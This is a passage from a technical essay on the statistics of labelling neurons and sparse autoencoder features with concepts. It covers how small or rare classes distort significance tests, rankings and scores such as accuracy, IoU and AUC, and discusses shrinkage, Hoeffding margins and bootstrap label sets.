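Some classes can't give a significant result whatever the unit does. The most extreme result for a class of five is that all five images activate the neuron. *Identifying Higher-order Combinations of Binary Features* (2014) gives a formula for the smallest p-value that Fisher's exact test can reach. With 2,500 active images out of 50,000 and a class count of $n_C$, it is

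$$p_{\min} = \binom{2{,}500}{n_C} \Big/ \binom{50{,}000}{n_C} \approx 0.05^{n_C}$$

Under the top-5% rule, the smallest possible p-value for a class with five images is about 3.1 in 10 million. The Bonferroni cut-off for 512,000 tests is 0.05/512,000, or about 0.98 in 10 million, so even a neuron that was active on every class B image and almost no others would not reach it. With six images, the smallest possible p-value is 0.16 in 10 million, so the class can pass.

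The minimum class size depends on the number of tests and on the base rate. If we choose the neuron in advance and test it against 1,000 classes, four images are enough. If a neuron is active on half of all inputs, a class needs at least 24 images to pass the correction for 512,000 tests, because such a neuron is much more likely to be active on every image in a small class by chance.

Untestable classes make the Bonferroni correction stricter than it needs to be. A test that can never reach the cut-off can never produce a false positive, so the correction doesn't need to count it. *Fast and Memory-Efficient Significant Pattern Mining via Permutation Testing* (2015) credits the statistician Tarone with noticing this first. His method leaves untestable hypotheses out of the correction.

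There is a complication. Leaving out tests relaxes the cut-off, which can make some of the excluded classes testable again. For a correction factor $k$, let $m(k)$ be the number of tests whose smallest possible p-value is at most $0.05/k$. Tarone's method uses the smallest $k$ for which

$$m(k) \le k$$

and rejects at $0.05/k$. At most $k$ tests can then produce a false positive, so the argument behind Bonferroni still keeps the chance of any false positive to 5%.

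Suppose 700 of the 1,000 classes have four images or fewer, and the other 300 have at least five. With 512 neurons, the larger classes account for 153,600 tests. Using this as $k$ gives a cut-off of 3.3 in 10 million. The smaller classes can't reach it, so they stay out of the correction, but a class of five now passes if all its images activate the neuron. Class A still falls short, because it has 12 active images and would need 14 instead of 15.

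We can use the smallest possible p-value to decide which tests to leave out without biasing the results, because it depends only on how many images are in the class and how many activate the neuron, not on how many do both. Dropping classes because their actual p-values were too high would bias the results.

The method is especially useful when researchers search through combinations of labels, as INVERT does. Extending "dog AND indoors" to "dog AND indoors AND at night" can't increase the number of matching images. If such a combination is untestable, every longer version of it is too, so an algorithm can skip them. *Fast and Memory-Efficient Significant Pattern Mining via Permutation Testing* describes the LAMP algorithm as the first successful use of this idea to correct for multiple testing in such searches.

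### Power for classes of 5, 50 and 500 images

A testable class may still have little chance of producing a significant result. This table gives the chance of detecting a true rate of 10% or 24% with a one-sided exact test, when the base rate is 5%:

| | 5 images | 50 images | 500 images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **One test at 0.05** | | | |
| Active images needed | 2 | 6 | 34 |
| Power if the true rate is 10% | 8% | 38% | 99% |
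| Power if the true rate is 24% | 35% | 99% | over 99% |
| **Corrected for 512,000 tests** | | | |
| Active images needed | impossible | 15 | 55 |
| Power if the true rate is 10% | 0% | under 0.01% | 25% |
| Power if the true rate is 24% | 0% | 20% | over 99% |

With five images, even a single uncorrected test has about a two-thirds chance of missing a neuron that responds at nearly five times its base rate. A search of the whole layer can find such a neuron reliably with 500 images, but not with 50. In that search, a class of six images can reach significance only if all six activate the neuron, which would happen only 53% of the time for a neuron with a true rate of 90%.

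Yan and colleagues suggest collecting more data until the estimate is precise enough. If a class makes up 0.1% of inputs, going from 50 images of it to 500 by sampling at random requires another 450,000 images. Searching directly for images of the class takes much less work. Images found this way can be used to estimate P(active | class) if they resemble the old ones, but not P(class | active), which depends on how common the class is.

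### Units that are rarely active

If a unit is rarely active, the estimate of P(class | active) comes from very few inputs, even when the class has many examples. This is true of many sparse autoencoder features.

Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, used autoencoders with about 131,000 features per layer on Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model. At most 32 of a layer's features can be active on any token, so the average feature is active on at most 0.024% of tokens. Some features are active on over 10% of tokens, about 400 times as often, so the average for the rest is even lower.

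Their text covered 15 languages, with roughly 40,000 to 120,000 tokens in each. If every language had 40,000 tokens, the total would be 600,000. A feature at the maximum average rate would be active on about 146 of them, and one at a tenth of that rate on about 15. If 12 of those 15 tokens were Thai, P(Thai | active) would be 0.80, with a Wilson interval from 0.55 to 0.93. Even this wide interval assumes that the 15 tokens are independent, but they may come from only a few sentences.

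P(active | Thai) would be 12/40,000, or 0.03%. Its interval, from about 0.016% to 0.052%, is narrow in absolute terms, but the upper limit is over three times the lower one. For rare events, the margin of error should therefore be judged relative to the size of the proportion, as *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events* (2021) recommends.

The same issue affects how we read the simulation by Yan and colleagues. For their rare class, with a frequency of 0.1%, P(active | class) had much larger errors than P(class | active). But the true values were 0.9 and 0.018, respectively. With 50,000 inputs, the standard errors would be about 0.042 and 0.0027, or 5% and 15% of those values, so P(class | active) is more precise in absolute terms but less precise in relative terms.

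Andrylie and colleagues avoid most of the uncertainty by considering only features that are active on more than 10% of tokens, and in at least 98% of examples, for at least one language. They found that 540 of about two million features were specific to a single language. This rule suits broad features of a language, but it would exclude a feature for one Vietnamese question word, even if the feature were entirely specific to Vietnamese.

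Rarely active units can also produce significant results from a single coincidence. Suppose an autoencoder feature is active on 12 of 50,000 images, and there are 1,000 classes of 50 images each. The expected overlap with any one class is 0.012 images, so a single shared image gives a p-value of about 0.012. If the 12 images all belong to different classes, the feature is significantly associated with 12 classes at a cut-off of 0.05, although its activations show no pattern.

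### Label errors in rare classes

Everything so far assumes that the labels are right. Suppose 0.1% of inputs belong to a class, and a labelling process finds all of them but also gives the label to 1% of the other inputs by mistake. In a dataset of 50,000, that produces 50 correct labels and about 500 wrong ones:

$$\frac{0.999 \times 0.01}{0.001 + 0.999 \times 0.01} \approx 0.91$$

So 91% of the labelled examples are wrong, even though the process labels 99% of all inputs correctly.

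If the neuron is active on 24% of real class A images and 5% of the others, it will be active on about 37 of the 550 labelled images. P(active | class) then appears to be 6.7%, with a Wilson interval from about 5% to 9%. This interval is much narrower than the one for 50 correct labels, but it excludes the true rate of 24%. More data with the same labelling errors would narrow the interval further around the wrong value.

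Random labeling errors hide real responses, but mislabeling lookalikes as members of the class can exaggerate a response. For example, if people label wolves as huskies and the neuron responds strongly to wolves, it will look like a better husky detector than it is.

A rate of 1% is optimistic for crowdsourced labels. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to mark which images matched a description. In a test on 300 images, with nine raters per image and clear descriptions such as "lizard", the raters were wrong about 13% of the time. If one rater with this error rate labelled the whole invented dataset, over 99% of the images marked as class A would not belong to it.

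Asking more people helps, but less than we might expect. Oikarinen and colleagues use Bayes' rule to combine the ratings with a prior probability that the class is present. In one version, this prior is 1% for every image, so if two raters say yes, the probability that they are right is 31%. With a prior of 0.1%, the correct value for class A, it is only 4%. The calculation assumes that raters make mistakes independently, so it overestimates this probability when an ambiguous photograph misleads everyone.

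The best results came from replacing the fixed prior with an estimate from SigLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a piece of text. With this estimate, the method needed only about a fifth as many ratings as other ways of combining ratings to reach a similar accuracy.

They also had to make sure that raters saw some examples of the class. Their budget allowed 90 images for each pair of neuron and description, and a random set of 90 would contain no class A image 91% of the time. They used SigLIP and the neuron's activations to choose more informative images, then weighted the results to correct for this choice. This method needed about one-thirtieth as many labels as random selection to reach the same accuracy.

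### Class counts in real probing datasets

Classes in actual use range from ten examples to tens of thousands. The last column gives the approximate margin of error for an observed share of 24%, if the examples are independent and correctly labelled:

| Dataset | Examples per class | Margin of error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Broden, smallest size allowed | 10 | 24 points |
| Broden, average scene | 38 | 13 points |
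| ImageNet validation set | 50 | 12 points |
| Part-of-speech sentences, adverbs | 300 | 5 points |
| Part-of-speech sentences, nouns | 2,000 | 2 points |
| Multilingual text of Andrylie and colleagues | 1,000 to 3,000 | 1.5 to 3 points |
| Broden, average colour | 59,250 | 0.3 points |

The Broden figures come from Zhou and colleagues, and the part-of-speech figures come from Saki Norouzi and colleagues. The margin is about 7 points for the half of the adverb sentences used to select neurons.

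ImageNet's validation set and the Wikipedia text used by Tang and colleagues have equal counts for every class by design. Class counts vary by a factor of three in the multilingual text used by Andrylie and colleagues. The imbalance is much larger in Broden, where the average colour has about 1,500 times as many examples as the average scene, and both can be candidate labels for the same unit.

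## How rare classes distort rankings and scores

When classes differ this much in size, ranking them by P(active | class) mixes precise estimates with very noisy ones, and the noisy ones tend to end up at the top and bottom. Larger classes reduce this problem. Some scores also barely change when a rare class is labelled wrongly, and more data doesn't fix that.

### Small classes at both ends of a ranking

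Suppose the invented neuron has nothing to do with any class, so its true rate is 5% for all of them. If there were 1,000 classes of the same size, we should expect these results:

| Images per class | Standard error of the share | Classes at 0% | Classes at 20% or more | Classes at 40% or more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 9.7 points | 774 | 226 | 23 |
| 50 | 3.1 points | 77 | 0.2 | practically 0 |
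| 500 | 1.0 point | practically 0 | practically 0 | practically 0 |

Class B's 40% is therefore a result that chance alone would produce 23 times among 1,000 classes of five.

Suppose 500 of the classes have five images and the other 500 have 50. The top 113 places would nearly always go to five-image classes, because a single active image gives them 20%. Five-image classes would also make up about 387 of the 425 classes at 0%. Someone might conclude that the neuron prefers unusual things after reading only the top of the list, or that it ignores them after reading only the bottom.

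*The Most Dangerous Equation* (Wainer, 2007) traces several expensive mistakes to ignorance of the formula for the standard error of a mean, $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, which implies that averages vary more when groups are small. The US counties with the lowest rates of kidney cancer are mostly rural and in the Midwest, South and West, but so are the counties with the highest rates, which makes clean air and fresh food a poor explanation for the low ones. A county of 100 people has one of the lowest rates in the country if nobody dies of the disease and one of the highest if one person does.

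Wainer's other main example is the movement to split large American schools into smaller ones, which arose partly because small schools were over-represented among the best. He and a colleague checked this for 1,662 schools in Pennsylvania. Of the 50 schools with the highest fifth-grade reading scores, six were among the 50 smallest (3% of the total), four times as many as expected. But nine of the 50 lowest-scoring schools were also among the 50 smallest.

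Ranking by statistical significance instead of by rate doesn't make the comparison fair. Gelman and Price (1999), in *All Maps of Parameter Estimates Are Misleading*, modelled radon levels in 274 counties with between 1 and 261 measured homes each. They assumed that a county's true level was unrelated to the number of homes measured. If we highlight the top tenth of counties by average reading, their formula gives a county with one measured home a 20% chance of being highlighted, compared with about 7% for a very well-measured county. Highlighting counties that are significantly above average instead favours the well-measured ones, because even a tiny excess there is significant.

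Gelman and Price also derive a score that gives every county the same chance of selection. It divides a county's excess by the spread we should expect from sampling noise and real differences combined. The chances are exactly equal only for continuous measurements, not for counts. Even when the chances are equal, the poorly measured counties on the list have lower true levels, on average, than the well-measured ones.

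### The selectivity index of a unit with no preference

The class selectivity index of Morcos and colleagues compares a unit's highest class mean with the mean of the other classes, so noise in the class means produces apparent selectivity. To estimate how much, suppose a unit doesn't distinguish between classes, its activations have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and there are 1,000 classes of $n$ images each.

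If the class means are approximately normal, each has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n}$. The highest of 1,000 independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. The average of the other 999 classes stays very close to 1, so

$$\mu_{\max} \approx 1 + \frac{3.24}{\sqrt{n}} \qquad \text{selectivity} \approx \frac{3.24/\sqrt{n}}{2 + 3.24/\sqrt{n}}$$

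| Images per class | Index, normal approximation | Index if activations are exponential |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 50 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| 5 | 0.42 | 0.51 |

The true value is zero in every row. The normal approximation is poor for five images because nonnegative activations with a standard deviation as large as their mean are usually skewed, and averaging five of them leaves much of the skew. The last column uses an exponential distribution with the right mean and standard deviation, which gives 0.51 instead of 0.42.

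The bias grows with the ratio of the standard deviation to the mean. That ratio is about 6 for a neuron whose activation is zero on 95% of images and exponentially distributed on the rest. Even if this neuron had no class preference, its index would be about 0.7 with 50 images per class and about 0.27 with 1,000.

Unequal class sizes also affect which class a unit appears to prefer. If 100 classes have five images each and 900 have 50 each, the unit in the table will almost always appear to prefer one of the small classes, which together hold about 1% of the images.

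Calculating the index on small batches makes the bias worse. *Feature contamination* uses batches of 1,024 images from ImageNet's validation set, or about one image per class, but it averages each class mean over all the batches before finding the highest. If it had calculated the index within each batch and then averaged the results, the unit in the table would have scored well above 0.5.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, calculated the index on each batch during training because they added a penalty on selectivity to the loss, but they used the whole test set for the results they reported. In a network for CIFAR-10, they reduced average selectivity by a factor of about 20, almost to zero, and test accuracy changed by only about 2%. They could measure an index that low because CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images for each of its ten classes, so the unit in the table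 would score about 0.02. On ImageNet's validation set, the same unit would score about 0.2 however little selectivity remained.

The bias can also change during training. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) tracks the index for the channels of ResNet-50, an image classifier, as the network trains. If activations become sparser during training, the index will rise even if no channel develops a preference. Shuffling the labels and recalculating the index at each stage would show how much of it is noise, and would also account for unequal class sizes.

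### Scores that barely depend on a rare class

*Accuracy*, the share of inputs on which the neuron and the label agree, can rank classes wrongly even without noise. The invented neuron agrees with the class A label on the 12 class A images that activate it and on 47,462 images that are outside the class and don't activate it, which gives an accuracy of 0.9495. For a class of five images, none of which activates the neuron, accuracy is 0.9499. This class ranks above class A even though the neuron never responds to it, because nearly all the agreement comes from images in neither class.

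Oikarinen and colleagues designed two tests for this kind of failure. In their example of a neuron for pets, P(class | active) couldn't separate "pet" from the overly general "animal", and P(active | class) couldn't separate it from the overly specific "cat". The tests imitate these two mistakes by starting with a neuron's correct label and damaging it:

1. In the *missing labels test*, they remove each positive label with probability one half, which makes the class too specific.
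2. In the *extra labels test*, they add the label to random other inputs until the class is about twice as large, which makes it too general.

A good score should fall both times. Oikarinen and colleagues scaled each score to run from 0 to 1, counted a drop of more than 0.001 as a fall, and required a fall for over 90% of neurons. They tried 18 scores in eight settings, using units from image models and from two versions of the language model GPT-2. They also simulated ideal neurons that were active on exactly the inputs in the class, with class frequencies from about 50% down to 0.01%.

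Only the first five scores in this table passed. The figures are the percentages of cases in which the score fell as it should:

| Score | Missing labels, real units | Missing labels, simulated | Extra labels, real units | Extra labels, simulated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correlation | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Cosine similarity | 99 | 100 | 99 | 100 |
| AUPRC | 96 | 100 | 99 | 100 |
| F1 score | 94 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
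| Intersection over union | 94 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| AUC, label predicts activity | 95 | 100 | 59 | 60 |
| AUC, activation predicts label | 53 | 60 | 100 | 100 |
| Accuracy | 24 | 60 | 70 | 70 |
| P(class \| active) | 99 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| P(active \| class) | 46 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

AUPRC is the area under the curve of precision against recall as the threshold varies. Oikarinen and colleagues use "AUC" for the version in which the label predicts whether the neuron is active, and "inverse AUC" for the other version, which INVERT uses. The two versions fail different tests.

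They attribute most of the failures to class imbalance, and the algebra for an ideal neuron supports this. Let $\gamma$ be the share of inputs that carry the class. The missing labels test removes half the labels, which creates disagreement on $\gamma/2$ of the inputs and lowers accuracy by $\gamma/2$. Doubling the class lowers accuracy by $\gamma$. INVERT's version of AUC falls by $\gamma/(2(2-\gamma))$ in the missing labels test. Intersection over union (IoU) falls by one half in both tests, however rare the class is.

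When a class is present in half of all inputs, removing half its labels lowers accuracy by 0.25 and INVERT's AUC by 0.17. For a class as rare as class A, the same change lowers them by 0.0005 and 0.00025. Doubling the number of labels for a class this rare lowers accuracy by 0.001, exactly the cut-off, and accuracy passed this test in 48% of simulations at that frequency. With a more lenient cut-off, accuracy would pass at this frequency but still fail for some rarer class.

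The results for real units fit the same explanation. On bird photographs, Oikarinen and colleagues kept only labels that applied to at least 5% of images, and INVERT's AUC passed the missing labels test for every unit. It passed for 21% of the output neurons of an ImageNet classifier, where most classes have a frequency of 0.1%. Imbalance doesn't explain why the two conditional probabilities fail, because for an ideal neuron each stays at 1 in one of the tests, whatever the class frequency.

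The random damage also seems to be a fair stand-in for realistic mistakes. When Oikarinen and colleagues replaced the random extra labels with the next broader category in WordNet, a hierarchy of word meanings, the scores that had failed still failed. But some figures changed a lot. For example, the pass rate for the AUC in which the label predicts activity rose from 17% to 52%.

Collecting more images would measure these gaps more precisely but would not widen them, so an accuracy of 0.9995 would still be nearly indistinguishable from a perfect score. In the simulation by Yan and colleagues, accuracy had the smallest sampling error of five scores for both a regular class and a rare one. Its error for the rare class was small partly because a rare class hardly affects accuracy.

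How researchers choose inputs can also make an otherwise reliable score misleading. Some evaluations of language model neurons mix strongly activating inputs with random ones to reduce labelling. With 25 inputs from the top 0.2% and 25 random ones, the pass rate for correlation in the extra labels test fell from nearly 100% to 60%. The strongly activating inputs dominate such a sample, so the result is close to P(class | active). Weighting the inputs to undo the oversampling would avoid this.

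### Passing scores and very small classes

Oikarinen and colleagues say that passing their tests is necessary but not sufficient for a score to be reliable. Passing is particularly weak evidence that a score is reliable for very small classes, because the tests mostly left such classes out. The simulations used 500,000 inputs, so even the rarest class had about 50 examples. For GPT-2, they used only the 500 most common tokens, partly to have enough positive labels. One clear failure is also not visible in the averages. In the missing labels test, the F1 score and IoU fell in only 57% of cases for the output neurons of a scene classifier.

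Correlation did best in their other comparison, which measured how well each score picked out the right labels for units with known functions. But correlation still gives too much credit to chance results in small classes. If a neuron is either active or not, its correlation with a class is

$$r = \frac{z}{\sqrt{N}}$$

where $z$ comes from the two-proportion z-test and $N$ is the number of images in the dataset. Ranking classes by correlation is therefore the same as ranking them by the z-test, which exaggerates the evidence from small classes. Class B, with two active images out of five, has a correlation of 0.016. A class of 50 would need eight active images to match it. For a neuron unrelated to either class, the first result has a probability of 2.3% and the second 0.3%.

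IoU has a different problem when a neuron is active on many more images than the class contains. If we apply the extra labels test to class A by adding 50 random images, the neuron will be active on about 5% of them. The class then has roughly 14.5 active images out of 100, and IoU rises from 0.0047 to 0.0056. Oikarinen and colleagues show in an appendix that IoU rises when the fraction of random images that activate the neuron is larger than the current IoU, as it is here. Correlation correctly falls, from 0.028 to 0.019.

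IoU can't exceed 0.02 for class A under the top-5% rule, but a higher activation threshold would raise that limit. Where they knew the right labels, Oikarinen and colleagues chose a threshold for each score by checking which worked best on a small set of neurons. They had no known labels for hidden neurons, so they treated the label with the highest IoU as correct, which gives IoU an advantage there.

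Cosine similarity fails for a reason unrelated to class size: it depends on a neuron's average activation, which the next layer can cancel out. When Oikarinen and colleagues added 1 to every activation of a set of bird-attribute neurons, the score for how well cosine similarity identified the right labels fell from 0.90 to 0.04. (These figures come from their table, but their text gives 0.99 and 0.01.) None of the other scores changed.

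### Dropping small classes

The simplest remedy is to leave out classes below some minimum size. Zhou and colleagues required at least 10 samples per class, and INVERT has an optional minimum. A minimum would also guard against results like those in the TabPFN study, where a neuron may have looked selective because of a rare diagnostic code.

A low minimum doesn't remove much noise. Among 1,000 classes of ten images each, all unrelated to the invented neuron, about 12 would still have a share of 30% or more by chance. Classes just above the minimum then fill the top and bottom of the ranking. With a minimum of 50 images, chance shares rarely exceed 18%, but the analysis excludes class B and every other class of its size.

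Removing rare classes may also remove the right label. Suppose a neuron is active on 90% of snow leopard photographs and 5% of everything else, and the dataset has five snow leopards among 500 big cats (invented numbers). If we drop "snow leopard" as a label, the best remaining label is "big cat", and the neuron is active on only 5.9% of big cat photographs. It then looks as if it responds to nothing in particular. Using a different score can't fix this, because the correct label is no longer a candidate.

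Excluding rare classes affects some units much more than others. A neuron that responds to all vehicles will keep its label under almost any minimum number of examples per class. Sparse autoencoder features are often active on very few inputs, so their best labels may be rare classes. A study that drops those classes could report that many features have no clear meaning, or give them labels that are too broad, when the limitation was the dataset.

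Merging small classes is a less drastic option. *Follow up on yesterday's posts: some maps are less misleading than others* (2020), a blog discussion of maps of the United States, recommends combining thinly populated areas until each has a large enough sample. If ten related classes had five images each and a true response rate of 24%, merging them would raise the chance of detecting the response in a single test from 35% to 99%. But if the neuron responded to only one of the ten, at 90%, the merged share would be 13.5%, and the strong response to one class would look like a weak response to the whole group.

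The same discussion criticises a map that used the same colour for places with low rates and thinly populated places with high rates. A list of the classes that activate a neuron can mislead in the same way if it leaves out small classes without comment, because readers will assume the neuron doesn't respond to them. Marking those classes as "too few images to judge" takes little effort.

A striking result in a small class can also be a reason to collect more images of that class alone. If the neuron is active on 40% of class B, about 20 of 50 new images should activate it, compared with two or three if it has nothing to do with the class. We would have to leave the original five images out of the new estimate, since they are the reason we picked class B.

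## Estimating instead of testing

Collecting 50 new images of class B takes time, and a dataset may have hundreds of classes that small. With only the original five images, 40% is a poor estimate of class B's true rate if most classes are near 5%. *Shrinkage* moves the estimate toward that typical rate. Other alternatives to a significance test are to put a margin of error on every class at once, measure how often a neuron's label changes, or improve the data.

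### The beta-binomial model

The usual model for shrinking shares has two steps. Each class's true rate $p_C$ comes from a beta distribution with parameters $a$ and $b$, and the number of active images $k_C$ then follows a binomial distribution with that rate. The beta distribution is the *prior*, which describes how rates vary across classes before we look at any one of them. After we see the data, the average of the plausible rates for a class is

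$$\hat{p}_C = \frac{k_C + a}{n_C + a + b}$$

This is the share we would get after adding $a + b$ imaginary images to the class, $a$ of them active. With $a = 1$ and $b = 19$, the prior adds 20 images, 5% of them active. Class B's estimate falls from 0.40 to 3/25, or 0.12, and class A's falls from 0.24 to 13/70, or about 0.19, so class A now ranks above class B.

The model also gives a distribution for each true rate. For class A, 95% of the probability lies between 0.10 and 0.28, and for class B between 0.03 and 0.27. The probability that the neuron is active on more than 10% of a class is 98% for class A and 56% for class B. A p-value can't provide these probabilities, but their accuracy depends on the prior.

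We can fit the prior from all the classes by choosing the $a$ and $b$ that make the observed counts most probable. The idea is easiest to see if all classes have $n$ images. Let $m = a/(a+b)$ be the average rate and $s = a+b$ the strength of the prior in images. The model predicts that the variance of the observed shares across classes will be

$$\frac{m(1-m)}{n}\left[1 + \frac{n-1}{s+1}\right]$$

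The part before the bracket is the variance from sampling noise, and the bracket is the factor by which real differences between classes increase it. With 50 images per class and an average rate of 5%, noise alone gives a standard deviation of 3.1 percentage points. If the observed shares have a standard deviation of 5.6 points, the bracket is about 3.3 and $s$ is 20. If they vary no more than they would from noise alone, $s$ is infinite and every class gets the same estimate of 5%, which is correct for a neuron with no preferences.

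### When the prior hides a selective neuron

A fitted prior describes typical classes, but interpretability researchers often look for exceptions. Suppose a neuron responds to snow leopards and almost nothing else, and all five snow leopard images activate it. With the prior above, the estimated rate for snow leopards is 6/25, or 0.24. Under that prior, a rate above 50% has a probability of about two in a million, so five images can't move the estimate far. If the other 999 classes all had rates near 5%, the fitted prior would be even stronger.

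A different prior avoids this. Suppose that, on average, one class in 1,000 has a rate that could be anything from 0 to 1, and that the rest have a rate of exactly 5%:

| | Observed share | Beta prior | One class in 1,000 is special |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Class A (12 of 50) | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Class B (2 of 5) | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Snow leopards (5 of 5) | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.86 |

The two priors give similar estimates for class A, which has 50 images, but very different estimates for snow leopards. For very small classes, the choice of prior largely determines the result, so a researcher who shrinks estimates should report the prior and try at least one other.

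The value we shrink towards also matters. If class B is a dog breed and the neuron is active on 30% of the examples of most breeds, shrinking B's estimate towards 30% makes more sense than shrinking it towards the average of all classes.

### Rankings of shrunken estimates

Class size still biases a ranking after shrinkage. Gelman and Price show in their radon paper that the highest adjusted estimates tend to come from well-measured counties, whereas the highest raw estimates tend to come from poorly measured ones.

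The same happens with the invented neuron. Suppose the true rates follow the beta prior exactly, whatever the class size, so 4.6% of classes have a true rate of at least 15%. These are the shares of classes that appear to reach 15%:

| Images per class | By observed share | By shrunken estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 20.8% | 0.5% |
| 50 | 6.4% | 3.0% |
| 500 | 4.9% | 4.5% |

A class of five is over four times as likely as a class of 500 to make a list of the top classes when they are ranked by observed share, but about nine times less likely when they are ranked by shrunken estimate. Each estimate is sensible on its own, but the list still partly reflects class size.

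Political scientists have the same problem with word counts. Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008), in *Fightin' Words*, wanted to find the words that distinguish Democratic from Republican speeches. They added prior counts to each word, compared its log-odds in the two parties, and divided the difference by its standard error. For a neuron, we can compare a class with all other images in the same way:

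$$z = \frac{1}{\text{SE}}\left[\ln\frac{k_C + a}{n_C - k_C + b} - \ln\frac{k_{\neg C} + a}{n_{\neg C} - k_{\neg C} + b}\right]$$

The standard error, SE, is the square root of the sum of the reciprocals of the four adjusted counts. With the same prior as before, $z$ is 4.8 for class A, 3.1 for the common class and 1.5 for class B. The prior stops class B from ranking first by chance. But dividing by SE turns the score back into a measure of evidence, which is why the common class, with a share of only 5.6%, ranks above class B.

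### One margin of error for all candidate labels

The margin of error that Yan and colleagues derive for all candidate classes at once needs no prior. It comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which covers the average of $n$ independent values between 0 and 1. The chance that the average is off by more than $r$ is at most $2e^{-2nr^2}$. They apply a Bonferroni correction, which allows each of the $|C|$ classes an error probability of $\delta/|C|$, and solve for $r$:

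$$r = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|C|/\delta)}{2n}}$$

For the two conditional probabilities and intersection over union (IoU), $n$ is the effective sample size, the number of images in the denominator. For accuracy it is the whole dataset, and for AUC it is $\rho(1-\rho)N$, where $\rho$ is the share of the $N$ images that carry the class. (The main table in the paper prints shares of the dataset where some of these counts should be, but the appendix has the right version for P(active | class).)

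Here are the margins for the invented dataset, with 1,000 candidate classes and 95% confidence:

| Score | Class A's score | Margin for class A | Margin for class B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 0.9495 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| IoU | 0.0047 | 0.046 | 0.046 |
| P(class \| active) | 0.0048 | 0.046 | 0.046 |
| P(active \| class) | 0.24 | 0.33 | 1.03 |
| AUC | 0.595 | 0.33 | 1.03 |

We can learn nothing about class B from the last two margins, but the smaller ones are no more useful. The margin for IoU is about ten times class A's score, and the margin for accuracy is ten times the largest effect that relabelling a class with a frequency of 0.1% can have on accuracy. Yan and colleagues suggest switching to another score when a rare class makes AUC converge slowly. That would reduce the absolute error, but the new score might barely depend on the class.

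The margins are wide partly because Hoeffding's inequality doesn't account for shares near zero varying less. A Clopper-Pearson interval with the same correction for 1,000 classes has a lower limit of about 5.9% for class A, just above the base rate, while Hoeffding's lower limit is negative. We would need about 2,100 images of every class to reduce the margin for P(active | class) to 5 percentage points.

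The theorem also implies, with 95% confidence, that the label with the highest observed score has a true score within $2r$ of the highest true score among the candidates. For classes of 50, $2r$ is 0.65.

The simulation with a rare class also gave large errors for AUC, as the formula predicts. In a second simulation, Yan and colleagues tested the search for a label. They created 1,000 candidate classes with frequencies from 0.01% to 10%, picked the one with the highest observed score, and compared its true score with the highest true score among the candidates. The shortfall shrank roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the dataset size.

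This second simulation is easier than a real search. It draws each class's overlap with the neuron uniformly between zero and the maximum possible. For the 90% or so of classes with a frequency below 5%, this makes P(active | class) equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The neuron is then active on half the inputs in a typical class, compared with only 5% of all inputs. With so many excellent labels available, picking the wrong one does little harm. In a real dataset, nearly all candidates may be close to the base rate, and the risk is that one of them looks good by chance.

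### Bootstrap sets of labels

A researcher may care less about the exact score than about whether the label would survive a new sample. Yan and colleagues estimate this with the *bootstrap*:

1. Draw a dataset of the original size from the probing dataset, allowing repeats.
2. Run the whole labelling method on it and record the label it chooses.
3. Repeat this $K$ times and count how often each label wins.
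4. Starting with the most frequent label, add labels to a set until they account for a chosen share of the runs.

The main experiment used $K = 100$ and a share of 95%. The method works with any labelling procedure, and it can require little extra computation because the activations need computing only once. For CLIP-Dissect, 100 runs added about 30% to the total time.

They also tried three networks, and the results varied a lot between them:

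| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-Base |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Runs won by the top label, CLIP-Dissect | 66.9% | 51.2% | 53.7% |
| Runs won by the top label, Network Dissection | 79.2% | 91.3% | 27.8% |
| Labels needed to cover 90% of runs, CLIP-Dissect | 3.1 | 5.9 | 5.6 |
| Labels needed to cover 90% of runs, Network Dissection | 2.1 | 1.3 | 7.0 |

Network Dissection is therefore the more stable method on two networks and the less stable one on ConvNeXt-Base. If we resampled the same images, it would usually give a ConvNeXt neuron a different best label, so publishing the original label alone would be misleading.

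Yan and colleagues go further and claim to guarantee a minimum probability that the set contains the right label. They assume that the right label is among the candidates and that its true score exceeds every other candidate's by at least $\Delta$. The proof has two problems.

The first is that it treats the $K$ runs as independent trials, each with a probability of at most $p$ of choosing a wrong label. But all the runs reuse one dataset, so an accident in it affects them all. Suppose the neuron has nothing to do with class B but is active on two of the class's five images by luck. If we choose between classes A and B by P(active | class), we will choose B in about 73% of resampled datasets, whether we draw 100 or a million. We can never choose a class if the neuron is active on none of its original images, even if it would be active on 40% of new ones. The bound on $p$ also applies to fresh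 samples, whereas a bootstrap sample contains only about 63% of the original images, some of them several times.

The second problem is the formula itself. In the December 2025 version by Yan and colleagues, the main text and the end of the proof give different expressions, with $p$ and $1-p$ exchanged. The main text has these the right way round, but the sum stops in the wrong place in both. If the set $S$ misses the right label, all $k(S)$ runs that chose a label in $S$ must be wrong. With independent runs, the probability that $S$ contains the right label is therefore at least the probability of fewer than $k(S)$ wrong runs:

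$$P(c^* \in S) \ge \sum_{i=0}^{k(S)-1} \binom{K}{i} p^i (1-p)^{K-i}$$

The printed sums stop at $K - k(S) - 1$ instead. With $K = 100$, $k(S) = 95$ and $p = 0.1$, the formula in the main text guarantees a probability of only 2.4%, and the one in the appendix practically zero. The corrected formula gives almost 100%, which is too optimistic because it assumes independence. If we drop that assumption but keep the bound on $p$, the expected number of wrong runs is at most 10, so the chance of 95 or more wrong runs is at most 10/95, and the guaranteed probability is about 89%.

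Even a $p$ of 0.1 is hard to reach. With 1,000 classes of 50 images each, the theory gives it for P(active | class) only if the right class's probability is at least 63 percentage points higher than every other class's.

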